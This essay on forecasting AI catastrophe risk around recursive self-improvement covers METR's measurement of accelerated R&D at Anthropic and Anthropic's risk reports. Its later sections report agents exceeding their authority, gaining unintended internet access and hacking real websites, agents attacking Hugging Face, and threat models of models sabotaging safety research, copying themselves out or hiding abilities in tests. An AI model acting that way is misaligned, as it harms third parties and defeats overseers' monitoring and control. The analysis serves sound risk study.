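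There is hardly any data on how much an extra point adds. Anthropic's engineers have reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. That is roughly 9% per point over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that acceleration is probably not yet self-sustaining, although they think the feedback is getting stronger.

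The 9% estimate is only slightly below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain an overestimate, which suggests that the true figure is lower. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did. The threshold also depends on the return to research. If that return were 1.9, the top of the range that Chan and colleagues cite, instead of 1, the threshold would be about 8%, and 9% would be just above it. The calculation is therefore more useful for identifying what laboratories should measure than for determining which side of the threshold we are on.

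### The recursive reproduction number

Burtsev's version resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic, which is the average number of people that each patient infects. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines

R = χ × a / σ

- *a* is the recursive gain: how strongly an improvement in AI's research ability would raise later research productivity if nothing got in the way.
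- χ is the operational closure: the share of that gain, from 0 to 1, that survives testing, integration and deployment and reaches the next system.
- σ is the frontier hardening: how quickly further progress becomes more difficult.

When R is above 1, a small improvement leads to a larger one in later development cycles. When R is below 1, its effect dies away. In one of Burtsev's scenarios the gain stays at 3 while the other two quantities change as AI approaches the limit of what current methods can achieve. His formulas give these values:

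| Share of the way to the limit | Closure (χ) | Hardening (σ) | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.75 |
| 20% | 0.88 | 2.5 | 1.06 |
| 50% | 0.99 | 4.0 | 0.74 |

At first, too much of each gain is lost in the pipeline for the loop to amplify itself. Once the pipeline improves, the loop amplifies itself until the remaining problems become too hard. A new scientific idea could raise that limit and start another such period.

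More money and staff speed up progress without changing R, so AI could improve very quickly while R is below the threshold of 1. Progress just above the threshold could look ordinary for some time. The threshold is not tied to a particular level of capability, and R could exceed it while people still take part in the research, if the laboratory uses AI's contributions efficiently. Because companies learn from each other, several could each have an R below 1 but a combined R above 1, so anyone judging whether the boundary is near would have to look at the whole industry.

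A threshold at R = 1 puts every case in exactly one regime, but conditions above it differ enormously. In the scenario in the table, AI takes about 12 years to go from human level to superintelligence. With a gain of 15 instead of 3, it takes less than six months. Burtsev chose these values to illustrate his model, not to forecast, but they show why R alone makes a poor boundary for estimating risk. It would put a world with 12 years to test and correct AI in the same regime as one with only a few months.

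### Limited computing power for experiments

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. A laboratory that doubles its AI workforce without adding chips may just get a longer queue of experiments.

Suppose that, in the laboratory that speeds up, the queue for chips limits the gain from doubling the number of researchers, so that research becomes only 1.1 times as fast. The next doubling of efficiency still takes 1.25 times as much work, so it takes 14% longer than the last, and progress slows. A shortage of chips can keep a feedback loop below the threshold even when AI does all the research and good ideas are plentiful.

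How much this matters depends on whether experiments must get larger as models do. If results from small models are a poor guide to large ones, researchers need ever larger tests. Chan and colleagues report that in this case the limited data rule out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. If small tests are informative enough, more efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so fewer experiments have to wait. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small models to some extent, and AI might find better ways to do this. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed.

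A study that Cunningham and colleagues cite provides some evidence for the bottleneck. It found that algorithmic progress has been about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones, so some of the best ideas may help only with more computing power. However, companies have had little reason to look for methods suited to small models, because they have had more chips every year. An AI limited to a fixed stock of chips would have a strong incentive to find such methods.

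Better AI also earns companies more money, which they can spend on more chips to develop still better AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop can make acceleration self-sustaining even if the research loop is too weak on its own. This acceleration would be slower because it requires building data centres, so people would have more time to notice it.

### Awkward cases and RSI that fizzles out

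METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, criticised Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 for overlooking that AI could greatly speed up research before it automated all of it. A boundary at full automation could therefore come too late. A boundary at the first self-sustaining acceleration could come too early, while people still check most of the work. The definition used so far, RSI that has become self-sustaining, requires both conditions:

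| | Progress would not keep accelerating without more people or chips | Progress would keep accelerating without them |
|---|---|---|
| People still do much of the research | Before the boundary | Before the boundary |
| AI does nearly all the research | Before the boundary | After the boundary |

The drawback is that p0, the risk without a crossing, has to cover some dangerous situations. In one, AI progress accelerates while overworked staff still try to review the work. In another, AI does nearly all the research and nobody understands it any more, although the gains from each generation to the next are shrinking. Anyone who estimates p0 by imagining ten more years like 2026 will leave both out.

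If RSI fizzles out before the acceleration becomes self-sustaining, the boundary was not crossed, even if AI had taken over the research. If the acceleration became self-sustaining and stopped later, the whole period counts as a crossing. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI will be better at improving some parts of the process than others. For example, if the code that runs calculations on a chip already uses half of the chip's capacity, AI can at most double its speed. In a note on the same paper, METR lists several other ways an acceleration could run out, but does not find the evidence for any of them strong enough to rule out a long acceleration.

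A three-month spurt belongs in the same regime as an intelligence explosion because nobody could tell them apart at the time of crossing. If the boundary depended on how the episode ended, nobody could recognise it when it mattered. The more capable AI also remains after a spurt. In Burtsev's scenario with a gain of 3, R is above 1 only briefly, but AI reaches human level about 11 years earlier than it would without any feedback.

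Whichever rule a forecaster adopts, she has to apply it both to the probability of a crossing and to the risk after one. Suppose she puts the chance of a crossing at 40%, and expects half of crossings to fizzle out, with a 5% risk of catastrophe, and the other half to continue, with a 35% risk. Her conditional risk after a crossing is then 20%, and crossings add 8 percentage points to her headline estimate. If she excludes the crossings that fizzle out from the conditional risk but still counts them in the probability, she multiplies 40% by 35% and gets 14 points.

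### Other ways to divide the future

A forecaster could also divide the future by how capable AI is. Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes narrow AI, "young" AI somewhat above human level, and mature AI that has taken over the world. The dangers differ by level. Narrow AI could spread a computer virus to weapons and robots across the globe, young AI might cause a catastrophe in order to escape its creators, and two mature AIs could fight a war. Turchin and Denkenberger expect the risk to peak between the first self-improving AI and the moment when AI gains global power, and to fall afterwards.

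Turchin and Denkenberger's levels match causes of harm to stages well, but real AI does not move through them evenly. A system can be far better at mathematics than any mathematician and still fail at ordinary office work. Cunningham and colleagues think self-improvement might at first accelerate only "narrow" abilities, such as optimising code. Turchin and Denkenberger also assume that young AI already improves itself, so we can't use their levels to tell how much of the danger comes from capability and how much from recursive self-improvement.

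In *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023), Anthropic divided scenarios by how hard alignment turns out to be. In the optimistic scenarios, existing methods are roughly enough. In the intermediate ones, alignment is achievable but takes a great scientific effort. In the pessimistic ones, nobody can make superhuman AI safe, and people should not build it. These scenarios exclude each other and differ greatly in risk, but they are hard to recognise because, as Anthropic warned, a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until AI became very powerful. Which scenario is correct is also already fixed, whereas AI development could cross the RSI boundary on a particular day.

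Regimes can also be divided by level of political effort. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has published risk estimates for several such levels. This division is useful to governments and companies because they can choose how much effort to make. But effort can change within months, so forecasters have to specify when and how to measure it.

None of these is a rival to RSI, since each can be combined with it:

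| | No crossing within the period | Crossing within the period |
|---|---|---|
| AI stays narrow | Criminals use AI to design a pathogen | AI improves its own code but remains weak at most other work |
| AI exceeds people at most work | People build an AI capable of a takeover themselves | AI passes human level before institutions can respond |
| Alignment is easy | Misuse is the main danger | A few people who control the AI could seize power |
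| Alignment is hard | Faults appear in released models, and people have time to study them | Faults pass from one generation of AI to the next |
| Little political effort | Companies race from one release to the next | Outsiders may not notice the crossing |
| Great political effort | Governments have years to set up controls | Governments may slow the loop by limiting computing power |

With only two regimes, a single p1 has to cover the whole right-hand column. Suppose that great and little effort are equally likely. With great effort, the chance of a crossing is 20% and the risk after it is 10%. With little effort, the chance is 60% and the risk is 30%. The overall chance of a crossing is then 40%. The overall risk after a crossing is 25%, higher than the simple average of 20%, because three-quarters of the crossings happen with little effort. A government that has decided to make a great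 effort should use 10% rather than 25% as its risk after a crossing.

More regimes would keep such information, but each added division multiplies the number of estimates. Two levels of effort and three of alignment difficulty, with or without RSI, make twelve regimes, and a forecaster would have to guess the risk in each with almost no data. It is reasonable for her to start with two regimes if she splits them further wherever she believes the risk differs greatly and someone could act on the difference.

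## How likely the boundary is to be crossed

Forecasters have to estimate the regime weight w1, the chance of a crossing within the chosen period, without a historical base rate, because no industry has ever automated its own research and then accelerated without people. They measure how much AI speeds up AI research today and choose a model of how that speed-up will change as AI improves. They then use both to forecast when AI might do nearly all the research and whether progress would keep accelerating after that.

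The weight also needs a stated time period. Suppose that in each year, if the boundary has not yet been crossed, the chance of a crossing is 10%. The weight is then 10% for one year, 34% for four years and 65% for ten. In practice the yearly chance will vary. Someone who thinks a feedback loop is already starting will put most of her probability on the next two or three years, so her weights for three years and for ten may be almost the same. Someone who expects slow automation could give a tiny weight for three years and a large one for ten.

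### METR's measurements at Anthropic

The most detailed measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

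METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. The main public evidence on speed comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index jointly estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model, so models can be compared on one scale even if they were given different tests. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. To detect acceleration, analysts fit two straight lines to the scores over time and divide the later slope by the earlier one.

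Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Based on these results and evidence it could not publish, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. This judgement covers only well-specified tasks, such as coding problems that a computer can grade.

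This result depends partly on unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the internal models rule out the explanation that progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Public models alone would leave that explanation open. Including the internal models also raised the estimate from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model.

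METR is confident that the acceleration does not come from faster growth in training compute. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it, but Luisa Rodriguez, who covered the report on the 80,000 Hours podcast, says they can't explain why it has lasted so long. METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra speed, and progress is now exactly twice as fast, then without AI it would be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

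The 80% is the least certain of METR's main figures, but some of the reasons for it are public. The acceleration began around October 2025, when Claude became good enough to write code alone for hours. Several researchers told METR that AI had sped up their area a lot, and one described trying ten ideas at once to see which worked. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude does from start to finish under human supervision also rose from almost none in early 2026 to about a quarter by August. But the timing could be partly a coincidence, and researchers may overestimate how much a tool helps them.

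Anthropic has not crossed the boundary as defined earlier. According to Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, the company's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant, and METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR did see signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

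METR also looked for anything that would stop further progress over the next twelve months, such as a shortage of computing power, data or ideas for better algorithms. It found no significant bottleneck, but its understanding of these obstacles changed several times during the assessment, and it is not confident in this conclusion (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but says that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. Seeing the redacted evidence might not settle the matter, since METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Chan and Huamani mention disagreements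 within METR's team in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*.

### Reasons to think the acceleration is smaller

Rodriguez considers Toby Ord's objection the strongest. Ord argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and that such runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. If one allows for that jump, the scores rise only about 1.4 times as fast as before. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the scores and reached an intermediate position, with a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate.

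METR itself gets 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Anthropic may have been catching up, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. If it was catching up, some of its speed came from closing the gap, and its progress should slow now that it is at the front. METR adds that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is.

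The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence other than the test scores, which are only the part that Anthropic allowed it to publish. According to Rodriguez, the redacted evidence made METR take the doubling more seriously. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, tried to cast doubt on the result with public data but ended up convinced by it. These are good reasons to believe that progress has accelerated, but weaker reasons to prefer 2 to 1.4, because preferring 2 requires trusting METR's reading of evidence that METR itself found hard to interpret.

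It is also unclear how far the acceleration extends beyond tasks that are easy to grade. Choosing a research direction is hard to grade, and AI would have to do it well to build its successors alone. But tests can miss progress. Improvement in AI's mathematics scores has hardly sped up, although AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

### Cotra's calculation

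If AI only doubles the pace of progress, it might seem to do about half the work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that it must do much more. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Her calculation has three steps:

1. Capability grows through more training compute and through better algorithms. Since compute has not sped up, algorithms must provide all the extra progress. If they provided half of the earlier growth, they must now improve three times as fast. If they provided two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. To allow for doubts about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
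2. Better algorithms require both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. Without extra computing power, researchers then need four times as much labour to make discoveries twice as fast, and nine times as much to make them three times as fast.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The number of human researchers still grows at about its old rate, so AI has to contribute more and more just to keep the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra raises her estimate from between four and nine to about ten.

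Cotra uses "tenfold labour" to mean that each researcher gets ten days' work done in a day, not that there are ten times as many researchers, who would get in each other's way. She stresses that the estimate is very uncertain.

The estimate depends heavily on how much progress has accelerated. In the following table, algorithms provided half of the earlier growth, AI causes the whole acceleration, and ideas have not yet become harder to find:

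| Speed of overall progress | Speed of algorithmic progress | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

Ord's objection therefore affects the estimate of labour more than the estimate of the pace of progress. If progress is 1.4 times as fast instead of twice as fast, the total labour needed falls by almost two-thirds. The estimate of labour also assumes that labour and experiments are equally important. If discoveries depended more on labour, a smaller gain in labour would explain the same acceleration.

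Cotra notes that her result is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal polls, staff who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about twelve times as productive, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally.

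The amount of code is another rough check. Kwa (2026), writing for himself rather than METR, concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He based this on Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. His estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. By the third quarter, the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The two figures have different baselines, but the size of the increase suggests that the amount of code is becoming a poor measure of research output.

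Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In Rodriguez's illustration of how this could happen, two years of progress takes one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. The last three steps would fit six years of progress at the old rate into ten and a half months. If the pace stayed at twice the old rate, the same period would bring less than two years of progress.

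Under Cotra's assumptions, for progress to go from twice to four times the old rate, algorithms would have to improve seven times as fast as they once did. That would take 49 times the original labour, with AI supplying the increase. This is more than five times the labour needed for the doubled pace, even before ideas get harder to find. If the staff polls were accurate and AI's contribution kept doubling every few months, it could reach that level in perhaps a year. It would take longer if the poll results were too high, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could hold progress back. METR thinks the acceleration may be increasing, but it has not shown that it is.

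### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety commitments, defines a threshold that comes before the boundary. Anthropic could meet it in two ways. The first is to have a model able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is to "observe or expect" progress at twice the normal rate, as long as AI is plausibly behind a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

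Anthropic changed its position on the threshold several times within a few months, as Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes:

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|
| August | AI research has sped up "by less than a factor of 2" |
| 26 October | The company might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and has missed an acceleration before |
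| 9 November | The new Mythos 5.2 model probably does not meet the threshold, though this is uncertain |
| 10 November | The company has met the threshold, judging by its overall progress and what it expects from future models |

The last two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the whole company. In August the public received a simplified account. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 in a private version of the same report and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from the private figures and thought that Anthropic might have crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

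Cotra concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the boundary. Part of the remaining disagreement is about which past period to compare the present with. METR's doubling is relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The policy also requires a comparison with the fastest sustained progress Anthropic ever made without much help from AI. If 2024 and 2025 were slow years, progress could now be twice as fast as it was then but less than twice as fast as it was in Anthropic's fastest period without much AI help.

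Anthropic's declaration is hard to assess because it rests on forecasts. Zinner observes that the company has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when. But waiting for proof would mean finding out late, because test scores reflect research done months earlier. McCandlish has promised a fuller report.

The declaration should raise the weight a forecaster gives the new regime, but a company can double its pace while people still do much of the research. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic has also said it does not currently expect that it could safely let Claude build its successors without meaningful human oversight.

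### Forecasts of different events

Published forecasts give dates for several events, but few of these events match the boundary. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance both deep learning and alignment. It has stated no probability of meeting this target, and could meet it while people still direct the work. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated the share of Anthropic's research that Claude does. He expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027 and thinks nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. His forecast is closer to the boundary but doesn't address whether progress would keep accelerating afterwards. It also assumes that AI will take over the last and hardest tasks as quickly as it did the first ones.

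In *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, the speedup in AI research reaches roughly today's level in early 2027, and superintelligence exists by the end of that year. If METR is right, Anthropic is a few months ahead of that schedule. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. He now says he was seriously wrong and that METR's report makes him think superintelligence within one to two years is much more likely. Shlegeris puts the chance of superintelligence within the next year at about one in three.

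| Forecaster | Event | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AI researcher | March 2028 | None (a target) |
| Todd | Nearly full automation of research at Anthropic | End of 2027 | "Plausibly" |
| Mowshowitz | Full RSI | Within a year, by naive extrapolation | None |
| Cotra | Superintelligence | Within a year, if acceleration compounds | None |
| Greenblatt | Superintelligence | Within one to two years | None, but higher than before |
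| Shlegeris | Superintelligence | Within a year | About 33% |

Averaging these dates would be meaningless because they refer to different events. Some of them, though not OpenAI's target, still set a lower bound on the regime weight. If superintelligence within a year is possible only through RSI, then Shlegeris must put the chance of a crossing in that year at a third or more, because RSI could also begin without producing superintelligence by the deadline.

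*METR Time Horizons* made a more cautious forecast in early 2026. It gave a median of three years to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once developers were using a sizeable part of their computing power for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and could no longer expand it so quickly. The slowdown had not appeared in Anthropic's scores by October 2026. This is only weak evidence against the forecast, which concerned a different measure and could still come true in 2027.

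### The range of reasonable weights

For a crossing to happen by a given date, AI must be doing nearly all the research, progress must be able to keep accelerating without more people or chips, and nobody must have stopped the process. Multiplying the chances of these conditions, each given the ones before it, gives the regime weight. The following numbers are judgements for a sceptical and a confident reader of the same evidence:

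| Deadline | Reader | AI does nearly all the research | Acceleration sustains itself | Nobody stops it | Regime weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | Sceptical | 15% | 40% | 80% | 5% |
| End of 2027 | Confident | 60% | 75% | 90% | 41% |
| End of 2030 | Sceptical | 45% | 45% | 75% | 15% |
| End of 2030 | Confident | 85% | 80% | 90% | 61% |
| Late 2036 | Sceptical | 70% | 50% | 75% | 26% |
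| Late 2036 | Confident | 95% | 85% | 90% | 73% |

The sceptical reader takes Ord's 1.4 seriously and expects AI to struggle with research judgement for years. She also doubts that ideas will stay plentiful enough for acceleration to sustain itself. The confident reader trusts METR's private evidence and expects Claude's share of the research to keep growing at its 2026 pace. Both readers also take political decisions into account. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called for an industry-wide slowdown, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express. President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive did not support the call.

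The evidence therefore allows a weight of roughly 5–40% on the boundary being crossed by the end of 2027, 15–60% by the end of 2030 and 25–75% by late 2036, ten years out. AI probably now causes most of a large acceleration at a leading company, so a much lower weight for the decade would be hard to defend. So would near-certainty by the end of 2027, because AI still depends on people for the most important steps in training.

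## Estimating the risk before the boundary

The conditional risk p0, the probability of catastrophe within the period if the boundary isn't crossed, has more evidence behind it than any other part of the estimate, because people can test today's models, watch them work and count what goes wrong. But this evidence covers the early years of a decade much better than the later ones, and small harms much better than large ones.

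### How a developer reaches a verdict

Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 commits it to a risk report every three to six months, as Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In the February report, Anthropic assessed the risk from automated research in five steps:

1. Describe how the harm could come about (the threat model).
2. List the models that could cause it.
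3. Describe what those models can do and how people use them.
4. Describe the safeguards.
5. Rate the overall risk.

The last step is the hardest to follow. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a long section on misalignment that shows how the company gets from evidence to a rating. It lists eight ways in which a model could deliberately do lasting damage, such as spoiling safety research or copying itself to outside computers. It then divides the possible faults into those that Anthropic knows about, unknown ones that affect a model's behaviour broadly, and unknown ones that appear only in particular situations. For each kind,

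risk = probability that the fault exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic describes these factors in words. It considers unknown broad faults "very unlikely" and thinks safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such a fault exists. Suppose a reader takes this to mean a 2% chance of a fault and a 40% chance that the safeguards fail, and adds her own guess that an unchecked fault would cause a catastrophe 5% of the time. The risk is then 1 in 2,500. If she instead reads "very unlikely" as 10%, the risk is 1 in 500.

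The factors also depend on each other. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz objects that if a model had a broad, unnoticed fault, Anthropic's safeguards would probably fail too, because the people who designed them would have badly misunderstood the model. If the chance of failure is 90% instead of 40%, the first reader's risk more than doubles. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is probably right, for now, that models are poor at acting covertly. But he is sceptical of its evidence, which comes largely from tests, because a model that could act covertly might hide that ability. Anthropic accepts that if it is wrong about this ability, many of its other claims fail.

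In February, Anthropic rated this risk "very low". By Mowshowitz's account, it later chose "low" because it had become less certain, although it thought its claims implied a "very low" risk. The rating reflects both the size of the risk and Anthropic's confidence in its estimate, so the change doesn't show how much more dangerous the company thinks its models have become.

### The verdicts on automated research

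In its February report, Anthropic also concluded that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed the argument and found that it did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, but the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

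METR nevertheless agreed with the verdict, because new evidence had appeared since the model's release. Opus 4.6 had failed at research in important fields in METR's own tests, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated such a field. A lack of public reports is evidence only for models that many outsiders can use. Anthropic keeps Model 2, the strongest model in the August report, for internal use, so a lack of public reports about it is not evidence that it can't automate a field.

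In August Anthropic had less test evidence. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security-focused commentary on the company's report, models had reached the top of Anthropic's best tests of research tasks. Outside testers had a similar problem. Only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, and The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* put Claude Mythos's range at 16 hours or above as early as March. Anthropic did measure how well a model could substitute for its researchers. Model 2 scored 62.8% on this measure, and Mythos 5, the company's strongest released model, scored 50.3%.

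For its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had much better access, including to a private version of the report. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. This is compatible with its view, described earlier, that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, because a model should cross that threshold before it becomes dangerous.

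But missing the warning can still increase the risk. As Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans to make its AI harder to steal and to monitor all its internal AI development by the time it reaches the threshold. A company that reaches the threshold without realizing it may put these safeguards in place too late.

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic could redact METR's review of the research section, and METR needs the company's cooperation to do such work at all. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports this dependence as a common criticism. The misalignment section received a lighter review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the report, although Anthropic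 redacted nothing from the review. METR's reviews are still valuable, because a reviewer that depended on Anthropic's goodwill found the company's February argument inadequate and said so publicly.

### Why a verdict expires

A verdict on a model applies only while that model is the strongest one in use. In 2026 Anthropic had newer models by the time METR published each of its reviews of the research sections:

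| | February report | August report |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker ones | Models that existed on 15 July |
| METR's review | 8 May | 5 November |
| Newer models by then | Claude Mythos Preview | Models 3 and 4 |

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explicitly excludes Mythos Preview. Models 3 and 4 finished training between August and October, according to The Indian Express. If progress is twice as fast, each verdict becomes outdated in about half the time, unless developers assess their models more often.

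A developer can extend its conclusion about one model's risk to later models if it says in advance how similar they must be to the first. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic did this in its pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. This works for small updates, but it would not have worked for Mythos Preview, which was a much larger advance on Opus 4.6 than Model 2 was on Mythos 5.

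The August report considers whether faults in present models could pass to later ones, but otherwise leaves out future models. Mowshowitz would like Anthropic to say what it expects from them. Without such a statement, Anthropic's "low", like Hubinger's, cannot be used as a value for p0.

### What the incidents of 2026 add

AI agents repeatedly acted without authorisation in 2026. Agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR investigated how the agents reasoned and worked together. According to Mowshowitz, models in an evaluation at Anthropic had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three cases. Anthropic discovered this only when the events at OpenAI prompted it to search its old records.

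Such incidents give forecasters something rare in this field, which is a frequency. Anthropic has also published counts from the monitoring of its own research and engineering agents, reported in Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*:

| Event at Anthropic | How often |
|---|---|
| A monitor blocks an agent's decision | About 1 in 47,000 decisions |
| A later automated check flags a transcript | 1–2 in 1,000 transcripts |
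| A high-priority case goes to a person | About 50 a week |
| A model with unintended internet access hacks a real website | 3 in 141,006 cases |

The rate of blocked decisions happens to be almost the same as the rate of hacks, but a blocked decision may have been a harmless mistake, whereas these hacks affected real victims and nobody stopped them.

None of these events was a catastrophe, which is reassuring but only weak statistical evidence that the risk is low. If something has not happened in *n* independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its probability in each trial is below about 3/*n*. Anthropic's agents made about a billion decisions in August 2026, so the absence of a catastrophe shows only that the chance per decision was below about three in a billion. At August's volume, that limit would still allow about three catastrophes a month. What we know about the models leads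 us to believe the true rate is far lower.

Forecasters could instead extrapolate from small harms to large ones, as seismologists do when they estimate the frequency of large earthquakes from that of small ones. Suppose that AI agents cause 100 incidents a year that cost at least $1 million each (an invented number). A disaster costing $1 trillion is a million times larger, or six steps of ten. How often it happens depends on how much rarer incidents become with each step:

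| Each tenfold increase in cost makes incidents | A trillion-dollar disaster happens about once in |
|---|---|
| 5 times rarer | 160 years |
| 10 times rarer | 10,000 years |
| 20 times rarer | 640,000 years |

A few dozen small incidents could fit any of these rows, although the first and last differ by a factor of about 4,000. The calculation also assumes that the same process produces small and large harms. This is roughly true of earthquakes, but an AI takeover differs from a hacked website in more than size. A takeover would probably require an AI that could keep people from stopping it, and no AI has shown that ability in any incident so far. The frequencies will also change as models improve and companies run more agents.

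The incidents are more useful as evidence about the separate steps that a catastrophe would require. They show that agents sometimes exceed their authority outside artificial tests. They also weaken the argument that a company would notice a misaligned model, on which Anthropic's rating partly depends. Mowshowitz asks how sure Anthropic can be of detecting such a model if it overlooked 141,006 cases of open internet access. The incidents provide little evidence about whether an agent could do irreparable damage. OpenAI's problems prompted Anthropic to find its own, which is the kind of learning from small failures that Barak expects before the boundary.

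Some of the harm also falls outside Anthropic's threat model, which covers deliberate damage by models but not honest mistakes. Mowshowitz argues that most of the harm at OpenAI was incidental, including damage to the training process. If he is right, a forecaster who considers only deliberate sabotage will underestimate p0.

### Misuse and other dangers

People can use AI to cause a catastrophe without any RSI. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 sometimes knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons in tests where they operated a computer. In August, Anthropic disclosed that a gap in one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse had gone unnoticed for eleven months. It raised its past rating of that risk, though not above "low". Small amounts of help are far from a finished weapon,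 but the gap shows that a safeguard can fail for most of a year even at a company that checks for such failures.

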